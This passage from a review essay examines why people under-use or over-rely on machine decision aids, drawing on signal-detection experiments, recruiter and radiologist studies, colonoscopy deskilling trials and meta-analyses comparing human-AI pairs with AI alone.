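The first explanation, which In-Mind considers the most important, is that people want to contribute. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may feel that approving every verdict is not doing the job. Wiczorek and Meyer came to a similar view after their results didn't fit the usual theory that people follow an aid when they trust it more than themselves. The students trusted the weak aid less than their own judgment but still let it lower their performance. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people think of the task as teamwork and let both partners influence the decision, whatever their abilities.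 This would explain why people use bad aids too much and good ones too little. It is still a guess, because the experiment neither measured whether anyone wanted to contribute nor varied how responsible they felt.

The second explanation is that people underestimate the machine. After practising with the strong aid, Wiczorek and Meyer's students rated their trust in it at 3.4 out of 5 and their confidence in their own decisions at about 3.5, although the aid was considerably better than they were. Students who trusted their aid more also tended to do better with it, while confidence in their own decisions made no difference. However, people in the dot and face-matching experiments can't simply have been unaware of how good the machine was, because the experimenters told them. In-Mind says that people act as if a machine is less reliable than it is even when they have seen the statistics,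 which describes under-use accurately but doesn't explain it.

The third explanation is that people trust human judgment more than a machine's. According to In-Mind, people are more likely to dismiss advice if they think it comes from an AI, even if they would accept the same advice from a person. This distrust might disappear only when people believe that a machine is perfect. An experiment by Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, seems to fit this explanation. They asked 36 people to detect financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted the most important sources of information. They told some people that the system was 100% reliable, told others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and told the rest nothing about its reliability.

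Only the people with the 100% system followed it systematically. Their median score rose to 100%, and they took half as long as before and looked at half as many sources. The other groups mostly searched for information as they had without the system, and their decisions were less accurate than the system's. On this evidence, the difference between 90% and 100% matters far more to people than the difference between 80% and 90%.

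That could be because people have no patience with imperfect machines. It could also be for a more sensible reason: a system that is wrong one time in ten gives people a reason to look for the error, while there is no point in checking one that is never wrong. But they misjudge how likely they are to find the error. The groups were also small, with around nine people in each if they were equal in size.

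Testing whether people trust machines less than they trust other people requires comparing machines with human partners. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people working with a fairly sensitive aid were much less efficient than pairs of people. This is consistent with a bias against machines, but it could also be because people can help each other in ways a simple aid can't, such as by explaining what they saw or admitting that they were guessing.

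I find the explanation from the dot experiments at least as convincing as these three. If people adjust their cut-offs too little whenever circumstances change, they will underuse good machines even if they have no particular feelings about machines. They also need to adjust more as the machine improves. For the person with a d′ of 2, the ideal cut-off is about eight times as far from its usual place with the 96% aid as with the 60% one. But this explanation doesn't explain why Wiczorek and Meyer's weak aid lowered people's performance when a small adjustment should have raised it.

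The way the aid presents its evidence seems to matter less than one might expect. In three experiments in Bartlett's thesis, people used the aid inefficiently whether it expressed its judgment as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio, a phrase, or a phrase combined with a position on a scale.

### A machine that can't prove itself

In the dot experiments, people learned the right answer after every decision, which often doesn't happen at work. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that someone who learns the right answer only in some cases may never find out that a machine is better, even with unlimited experience and no bias against machines.

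The decision maker might be a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, and updates their opinion of it whenever they learn whether it was right. But they learn this only about patients who have the biopsy, because they never find out whether the patients they send home were ill.

I私 made up the numbers in this example. Ten of every 100 patients have the disease. The doctor recognises 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, and orders a biopsy if the chance of disease is at least 10%. The machine could be one that gets 90% of each group right or one that gets 70% right, and it is in fact the better one.

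At first, the doctor trusts the machine and orders biopsies for the patients it flags. Out of 100 patients, it flags nine of the ten who are sick and nine who are healthy. A correct flag is slightly more likely to come from the better machine (90% against 70%), so each one multiplies the odds that this is the better machine by 1.29. A false alarm is three times as likely to come from the worse machine, so each one divides the odds by 3. Together, nine correct flags and nine false alarms would divide the odds by about 2,000. The machine also correctly clears 81 healthy patients, but the doctor never finds out because those patients don't get biopsies.

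Long before the odds fall that far, the doctor goes back to relying on their own judgment. They now order biopsies for the patients they suspect, including some the machine has cleared, and learn that it was usually right to clear them. Their trust recovers and they start following the machine again, but its false alarms then lower their trust. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle continues forever when the disease is rare enough, which in the example means that fewer than about a third of patients have it. Above that level, the doctor eventually becomes certain that the machine is better.

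The doctor can make the opposite mistake when a disease is very common. Even if the machine is the worse one, most of its flags will be correct, and the doctor may become permanently convinced that it is better. In the example, this can happen when more than about 65% of patients are sick.

The doctor in the model overlooks how often the machine flags patients. The better machine would flag 18 patients in every 100 and the worse one 34, so counting the flags would eventually show which machine it is, without any extra biopsies. Real doctors may not think of this either, but the machine's quality can, in principle, be learned.

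The model explains how under-use could persist in a hospital for years, but it doesn't predict that people will use machines worse as the machines improve. If the better machine gets 99% of each group right instead of 90%, it raises far fewer false alarms, so the doctor fails to learn its quality only when fewer than about 9% of patients have the disease.

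## Does a better machine make people try less?

People who under-use a machine still examine the case themselves. A reliable machine gives them less reason to do so, and if they stop, they miss the few errors it still makes.

### The cost of checking

Checking a machine takes effort and pays off only when the machine is wrong. Suppose a radiologist can either accept the machine's verdict or study the scan. Studying it takes time worth $10, catches 80% of the machine's errors and never spoils a correct verdict. Each error that gets through costs the radiologist $200 in extra work and embarrassment. The expected benefit of studying a scan is then

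machine's error rate × 80% × $200.

| Machine alone | Expected benefit of checking | Does the radiologist check? | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $32.00 | Yes | 96% |
| 90% | $16.00 | Yes | 98% |
| 95% | $8.00 | No | 95% |
| 99% | $1.60 | No | 99% |

The radiologist stops checking once the machine's error rate falls below 6.25%, because the benefit of checking is then less than its $10 cost. As a result, the pair is less accurate with the 95% machine than with the 80% one, so the strongest of the three claims holds. The middle claim fails, because a radiologist who accepts every verdict does just as well as the machine. In practice the drop would probably be more gradual, since people can keep checking the scans that look difficult.

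It is reasonable for the radiologist to stop checking. With the 90% machine, each scan costs them $10 for the check and an average of $4 for the errors that remain. With the 95% machine, they skip the check, and errors cost them an average of $10 per scan. A better machine can't leave them worse off, because they could always keep checking.

A better machine can raise the total cost of a scan when errors cost other people more than they cost the radiologist. If the full cost of an error is $1,000, the average scan costs $30 with the 90% machine, including the radiologist's time, and $50 with the 95% one. The hospital could fix this by penalizing the radiologist more for errors, but the penalty needed rises as the machine improves. The radiologist would have to lose at least $250 per error to keep checking the 95% machine, and $625 to keep checking a 98% one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI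 Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bastani and Cachon similarly conclude that stronger AI can make human vigilance harder to reward.

People who check less can also do something else with their effort. In Qi and Wang's model, workers divide a limited amount of effort among projects. When the AI improves, they put less effort into each project and complete more projects. If they judge the AI correctly, total output rises.

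### When an organisation might want a worse machine

An organisation that can't make its staff check a machine's work might consider giving them a less reliable machine, so that checking is more clearly needed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this would make sense. In their model, an organisation must choose between projects without knowing which are good. An AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability E. An employee also investigates, and the more effort they make, the more likely they are to learn what the projects are worth. The employee would pick a personal favourite, which is worth only a fraction α of the best project's value to the organisation. If neither finds anything, the organisation chooses no project and gains nothing.

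When the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only if the AI fails, so effort falls as E rises. In the simplest version of the model, the employee succeeds with probability 1 − E. As a share of the best project's value, the organisation can then expect

E + (1 − E)² × α.

The first term covers the cases where the AI succeeds, and the second covers those where it fails and the employee succeeds. If α is 0.8, the organisation gets 0.80 with no AI and only 0.70 with an AI that succeeds half the time. The AI must succeed 75% of the time to bring the organisation back to 0.80. Above that rate, every improvement helps, so a perfect AI gives the best result.

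Effort falls more slowly if the employee has the final say, because an employee who finds a favourite project can then choose it. Even so, Athey and colleagues show that the organisation may do better with an AI less reliable than the best available. It may even prefer what they call an antagonistic AI, which favours projects the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them.

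The result holds only if effort responds strongly to the AI's reliability and the employee's interests are fairly close to the organisation's. Otherwise the drop in effort harms the organisation too little to justify giving up a better AI. The result also assumes that the organisation cannot reward effort directly, since the model lets it choose only the AI and who decides.

The result also depends on the employee choosing how hard to work before learning whether the AI has found anything. This AI never gives a wrong answer, so an employee who could wait would work only on the cases where it found nothing, and a better AI would do no harm. The model is therefore a better fit for a driver who must stay alert in case a self-driving system fails than for a radiologist whose program marks some scans as uncertain. But waiting doesn't help a radiologist whose program makes errors that look just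 like its correct verdicts.

### An experiment with recruiters

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the most direct test. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

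Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or one that was practically perfect. The instructions included the AI's accuracy. Recruiters learned the right answers during the first 12 applications, but not during the 32 that counted. The table gives the results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, adjusted for differences such as education and hourly rate.

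| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI** | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| **Correct decisions** | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| **Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10)** | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| **Seconds per application** | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| **Clicks per application** | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters did one percentage point worse with the 85% AI than with the 75% one, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on the second measure, which gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones, but it was still only borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a more accurate AI can make the pair do worse, but it is better evidence that ten extra points of machine accuracy can fail to improve the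 pair's performance.

The human contribution fell by about as much as the machine improved. The averages imply that, in every 100 applications, recruiters with the 75% AI corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and overturned about 23 of its correct recommendations. With the 85% AI, they corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 correct recommendations. These figures are rough, since correcting 24 of 25 errors seems too good for people who were right only 72% of the time when working alone. But they suggest that recruiters with the better AI missed a larger share of its errors, as the theory predicts, while still rejecting many correct recommendations.

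Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer. "Falling asleep" therefore doesn't quite describe the effort results, since it was the 75% AI that changed behaviour. Recruiters using it didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, which is what the clicks measured, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

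Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that simply following the 85% AI would have produced 85% accuracy, so these recruiters relied on it too little. Collins also notes that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the weaker AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". These descriptions, rather than the AI's accuracy, may have caused the difference between the groups. Collins calls for a replication that mixes the descriptions, and expects the effect on time to hold up better than the effect on accuracy.

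Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick, who wrote in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The recruiters with the better AI were right about two percentage points more often, though this too could be chance.

### Complacency and automation bias

The idea that reliable machines make people careless is much older than current AI. Researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms used the term *complacency* for monitoring an automatic system too little, and *automation bias* for relying too heavily on a machine's advice when making decisions. Automation bias can cause commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence for both kinds of error in 2010.

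Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied these problems with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault. People could check the diagnosis by clicking on two to four gauges and graphs, each shown for ten seconds. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted the aid's diagnosis the one time it was wrong. Most of them hadn't checked all the relevant readings, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip checks.

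Manzey and colleagues found that the aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than its successes did. They also found that some people accepted a wrong diagnosis even after doing the checks. Some of them discounted readings that contradicted the aid, and others looked at the readings without taking them in, so making people open the evidence is not enough to make them use it.

If failures keep people checking, a better machine gives them fewer reminders to check. But these two experiments varied how much of the work the aid did and people's experience with it, not its overall accuracy. In the first, 56 engineering students did better with the aids than without them, despite their complacency. The results show how people miss a reliable machine's errors, but not that those misses outweigh the benefit of having fewer errors to catch.

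### Loss of skill

People can start paying attention again whenever they choose, but regaining a skill that has faded from lack of practice takes longer. The best-known evidence of this kind of skill loss comes from four Polish centres where doctors used AI to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The review's search found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

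The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. It also reports that the detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, which is lower than the rate without AI in the earlier period. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed.

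One possible explanation is workload. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. The mix of patients may also have changed. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell most in the centres where it had been highest, which Budzyń's team took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. This pattern could also be regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes.

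A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Mori was also senior author on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
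|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, they performed about as well once the AI was removed as they had at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss of skill is possible. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level.

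The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Neither study compared a better AI with a worse one, so we can't tell from them whether skills fade faster as machines improve. The doctors in these studies still looked at every case. A person who stops making a judgment altogether presumably loses more practice than they did.

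### Machines that make people try harder

A machine can also make people try harder. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model a person with limited mental capacity who gets accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. They find that the machine's information always makes decisions more accurate on average, but can lead the person to think harder than they would alone.

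A variation on the checking example shows one way this can happen. In it, only 3% of knees are torn, and studying a scan always gives the right answer. Without a machine, the radiologist studies no scans, because calling every knee healthy costs an average of $6 per knee (3% × $200), less than the $10 it costs to study a scan.

With a machine that is right on 80% of torn knees and 80% of healthy ones, the radiologist studies the 22% of scans it flags, because a flagged knee has an 11% chance of being torn, which is high enough to make it worth studying. With a 97% machine, a flagged knee has a 50% chance of being torn, and the radiologist studies 6% of scans. With a 99.9% machine, 97% of flagged knees are torn, so the radiologist accepts every result and again studies no scans.

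Effort therefore rises when people are given a fairly good machine and falls as the machine approaches perfection. Boyacı and colleagues compare having a machine with not having one, so their result doesn't contradict the checking argument. That result also fits Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who worked longest with the 75% AI and spent similar amounts of time with the 85% AI, the perfect AI and no AI.

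### Checking too little and overriding too much

People sometimes rely on machines too much, but a review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that overall they more often rely on them too little. The paper contrasts physicians who abandon correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion with judges who ignore helpful bail recommendations.

Whether people try less seems to depend largely on whether forming an independent judgment takes extra work. In the dot and face-matching experiments, people had to look at a picture anyway, and the clinicians had to record a diagnosis before they saw the machine's. Trusting the machine saved them little effort, and they mostly under-used it. In the life-support simulation, checking was a separate task that many people skipped.

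The error rate also matters, but mainly in combination with how much effort checking takes. People kept overruling a nearly perfect face-matching system, because looking at two photographs takes almost no effort. In Starke and Baber's fraud experiment, where people had to search for evidence, only those who believed the system was perfect searched much less.

Experience seems to make people more likely to under-use AI. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters gained 11 points from the perfect AI, compared with 17 for the less experienced. The more experienced group appeared to gain more from the 75% AI, though the groups were too small to be sure. But if the Polish result is right, experience may not protect people from losing skills.

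The same person can also accept bad advice in some cases and reject good advice in others. Someone who studies a case less closely becomes worse at telling good advice from bad, but doesn't necessarily become more willing to accept advice. The recruiters with the 85% AI missed about half of its errors and still overturned about a fifth of its correct recommendations.

Underrating and overrating a machine have different consequences when it improves. In Qi and Wang's model, people who underrate the AI still achieve more as it gets better, but more slowly than they could. People who overrate it can cut their effort so much that performance falls as the AI improves over some range. Kong and colleagues found that people tend to give AI advice too little weight, so slower gains are probably the usual result when people judge the case anyway. A fall in joint accuracy is more likely in jobs such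 as monitoring an automatic system, where checking is tedious and the person may go months without seeing an error.

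## What does the evidence as a whole show when the machine is the stronger partner?

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, human-machine pairs did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and the loss came from cases where the machine was the better one. The team searched for studies from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, describing 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several arrangements or measured performance in several ways.

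Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose radiologists average 75% with a machine that scores 80% alone, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The pair's g against the machine is about −0.5. A g of 0.2 conventionally counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. But g doesn't show how many more cases the pair gets wrong than the machine alone. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the same five-point shortfall would give a g of −1.

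| | Effect sizes | Pair against its better member | Pair against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| **AI stronger** | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| **Human stronger** | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| **Decision tasks** | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| **Creation tasks** | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

The overall loss of 0.23 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the AI was stronger, pairs performed a little over halfway from the human's level to the machine's. That is only slightly better than if they had tossed a coin to choose whose answer to use each time they disagreed, although the comparison is rough because the two columns don't use exactly the same measure.

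Pairs gained most over the human alone when the AI was stronger. The team first called gains over the human alone "weak synergy", but renamed them "augmentation" after a reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour questioned the term, since Google and Word also make people perform better. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because statistical tests suggested that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. The same tests found no such bias when pairs were compared with their better member working alone.

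In decision tasks, people chose between options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks alone was not (interval −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does well, so the partners can divide the work. In most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then picked an answer.

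Results varied widely around these averages. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons. If the true effects follow a bell curve, their estimated spread implies that about a third of pairs in which the AI is stronger than the human would still beat the AI alone. A stronger machine therefore makes complementarity less likely but still possible.

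### Why did stronger humans gain?

Pairs with a stronger human do better than that human alone, so averaging can't fully explain how pairs perform. If it did, a person who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 70% of the time would together reach about 75%, which is worse than the person alone. A pair with a stronger machine would likewise do worse than the machine alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone, one of the three, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Their main example is the pair of experiments on hotel reviews and birds. Only the bird-watchers, who were better than the machine, achieved complementarity.

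The same pattern can appear even if everyone judges advice equally well. Suppose people keep 85% of their right answers when the machine wrongly contradicts them, and accept 40% of its correct advice when they are wrong. Suppose also that they never change an answer the machine agrees with, and that their errors are independent of the machine's.

| Human alone | Machine alone | Pair | Against the better member | Against the human |
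|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 82.0% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 70% | 80% | 77.5% | −2.5 | +7.5 |

People have identical habits in both rows, yet only the first pair is complementary. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, the human made the final decision. Someone who mostly sticks to their own answers stays close to their own accuracy, which does no harm if they are the better judge. If the machine is the better judge, they have to accept a lot of its advice just to match its accuracy.

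The test also differs between the two situations. When the human is stronger, beating the better member is the same as beating the human alone. The +0.46 therefore means that people gained from a weaker machine's advice, which they could do by taking a few good suggestions. (The table gives +0.40 for the same comparison only because that figure comes from a different statistical model. A model fitted to these cases alone gives 0.39 for both.) When the machine is stronger, a person who takes a few good suggestions still does worse than the machine alone.

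The review supports the claim that pairs tend to do worse than a stronger machine, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a machine improves, because it compares different experiments, and those with a stronger AI also differed in their tasks, participants and software. In the hotel and bird experiments, the machine's accuracy was the same but the people's changed. Nothing in the review suggests that better machines lower the pair's own performance. People gained more when the machine was stronger than they were, although this too is a comparison across experiments.

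### Newer machines

The review's search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of its experiments involved chatbots. The average effect against the better member showed some signs of progress, going from −0.56 in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, about zero in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023.

The same team has since repeated its review for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. A model from another company checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

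The results resemble the earlier ones. Pairs did better than people alone (g = +0.53) and worse than their better member (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown or shrunk. The apparent progress up to 2023 has not carried over to generative AI, at least in published experiments. Since the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the systems in it are probably well behind today's.

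The clear gain for stronger humans in the first review does not seem to have reappeared. In the experiments that tested the AI alone, pairs outperformed people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. Outperforming a stronger human is the same as complementarity. If that gain has disappeared, simple averaging is harder to dismiss for chatbots than it was for older systems. But the team treats this analysis as exploratory, and only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. Most research on working with generative AI still can't show whether the machine would have done better without the person.

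### What the experiments withheld

Some of the losses may come from tasks in which people had nothing to add. In the 2024 review, the average effect against the better member was −1.08 when the task used numerical data and +0.07 when it used images. It was −0.59 for simple statistical models and almost zero for deep learning, the kind of AI behind modern image recognition and chatbots. These categories overlap, so the review can't separate their effects. But if a person has to predict a house's price from a few numbers, and a good model already uses all of them, the person could add little even with perfect reasoning. An estate agent who could walk through the house might add more, because they could see things the numbers leave out.

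A related objection from Hullman, Kale and Hartline is that many experiments of this kind don't give participants the information that even an ideally rational person would need to identify the right answer, so the results are poor evidence that people are biased. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) take up this objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and argue that most experiments also gave people no chance to learn.

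A re-examination of all 74 papers in the 2024 review recorded how each experiment worked. In a typical experiment, people attended a single session, had no practice and made about 30 decisions without learning whether they had been right. Only ten papers included feedback on outcomes, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The table shows the average effect compared with the better member, with the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

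| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **All experiments** | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| **Experiments in which the AI explained its advice** | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, with the data only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. In experiments with explanations, the ratio is 21. This could explain why the original review found that explanations made no difference on average. Explanations may lead people to accept both good and bad advice until feedback teaches them which explanations to believe.

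Berger and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic picture reflects how researchers have studied the question. Their criticism of the experiments is convincing, but their evidence that feedback helps is weaker. Only 24 effect sizes come from experiments with both feedback and explanations, and at least 36 of the 98 with feedback come from one paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else could have caused the better results, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested feedback alongside each of the other factors the original review used to explain its results, the association between feedback and better results stayed positive every time.

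Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment compared people with and without feedback. Feedback helped those with the strong aid a good deal, but they still did slightly worse than the aid. People in the dot experiments also did worse than their machine despite feedback.

Learning to rely on a better machine can only bring the pair up to the machine's level. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree with a better AI if the task gave them useful signals. To do better than the machine, people would have to learn which of its answers are wrong, and a machine that seldom errs gives them few examples to learn from.

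### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known result with a stronger AI comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial run in late 2023. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, they proposed three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

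The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The ratio of the score for doctors with GPT-4 to the score for GPT-4 alone is about 0.83, and the doctors gained only 2 of the 18 points they could have gained by matching GPT-4.

Several features of the trial make the gap look larger than it might be in a clinic. The researchers refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors had to write their own, and 16 of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. The scoring rewarded complete answers, so a doctor short of time could lose points for leaving out something they knew. On the final diagnosis, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with doctors without it, although the confidence interval runs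 from 0.9 to 4.0.

The doctors also had little to contribute because other clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, picked out the relevant findings and summarised them. The doctors and GPT-4 therefore read the same text. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis by chatbots without a doctor. The trial is better evidence that access to a strong chatbot isn't enough to make doctors perform as well as the chatbot does.

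Chatbots can nevertheless help doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial by some of the same institutions, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to care for patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources. This augmentation may have been easier to achieve because the questions had no single right answer on which the doctor and the chatbot could disagree.

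### Radiologists who misjudge the machine's evidence

Trials like these show how far a pair falls short, but not which mistake the doctors made. In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave radiologists an AI's predictions, and average performance didn't improve. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists made two mistakes: they gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment.

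The same group of professionals shows both of these faults, which are the ones that Kong and colleagues and Amin and colleagues model. The faults have opposite effects, but they don't simply cancel out, because a radiologist with both still can't tell which predictions contain something new. The result concerns augmentation, so by itself it doesn't show that the radiologists did worse than the AI would have done alone.

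Radiologists can also follow a machine too readily. Margondai and colleagues describe another 2023 experiment, by Dratsch and others, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but they were still misled. Accepting a wrong suggestion doesn't make the pair less accurate than the machine alone, but it reduces what the hospital gains from having a radiologist check the machine, because a check can improve the result only when the machine is wrong.

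### A chatbot that people could question

The clearest apparent exception involves conversation with a chatbot. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first working alone and then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, although it had scored more than 15 points higher than they had on their own.

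Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, after adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. People also improved on questions that the chatbot couldn't answer alone, so they must have done more than copy its answers. They could ask for an explanation, notice a mistake in it or try the question another way. The pairs were realising some of what Hemmer and colleagues call the collaborative part of their potential, which comes from cases that both partners would have got wrong alone.

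Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people saw an AI's recommendation and sometimes its reasons, but couldn't reply. Those pairs gained only on questions the AI got right, and on every question it got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The pairs achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's.

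This second analysis also weakens the case for feedback, because the same paper supplies more than a third of the effect sizes from experiments with feedback. That paper reported complementarity on all three of its tasks. Riedl and Weidmann find that the result probably extends to similar questions on the two tasks that involved judging whether reviews were positive. On the third task, which used logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, the result may depend on the particular questions the experimenters chose.

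Their chatbot results also bear on Malone's explanation for why stronger humans gain. People who did well alone tended to do well with a chatbot, but the correlation was only moderate. When they started with a right answer, more able people were no less likely to switch to a wrong one. They should have switched less often if skill at a task brought much skill at judging advice. Carragher and Hancock also found that people who were good at matching faces were no better at using the face-matching system.

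But the exception is in doubt. Kong and colleagues, who appear to have used data from the same experiment, concluded that people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the score used for GPT-4o alone, since a chatbot's accuracy depends on how the question is worded and whether it can reason before it answers. People scored 55.5% alone, and adding Riedl and Weidmann's 24-point gain puts the pair at roughly 80%. If different instructions raised GPT-4o's own score from 71% to above 80%, the pair would do worse than GPT-4o alone.

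Goh and colleagues' trial has the same difficulty in reverse, because GPT-4 got its 92% with instructions that doctors had carefully refined. A program that reads knee scans has a fixed accuracy on a given set of scans, but the accuracy of a chatbot working "alone" still depends on who wrote its instructions. To find out whether its doctors add anything to a chatbot, a hospital would have to test the chatbot with the instructions and patient information it would have if no doctor were involved.

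## What helps a human correct a machine that is usually right?

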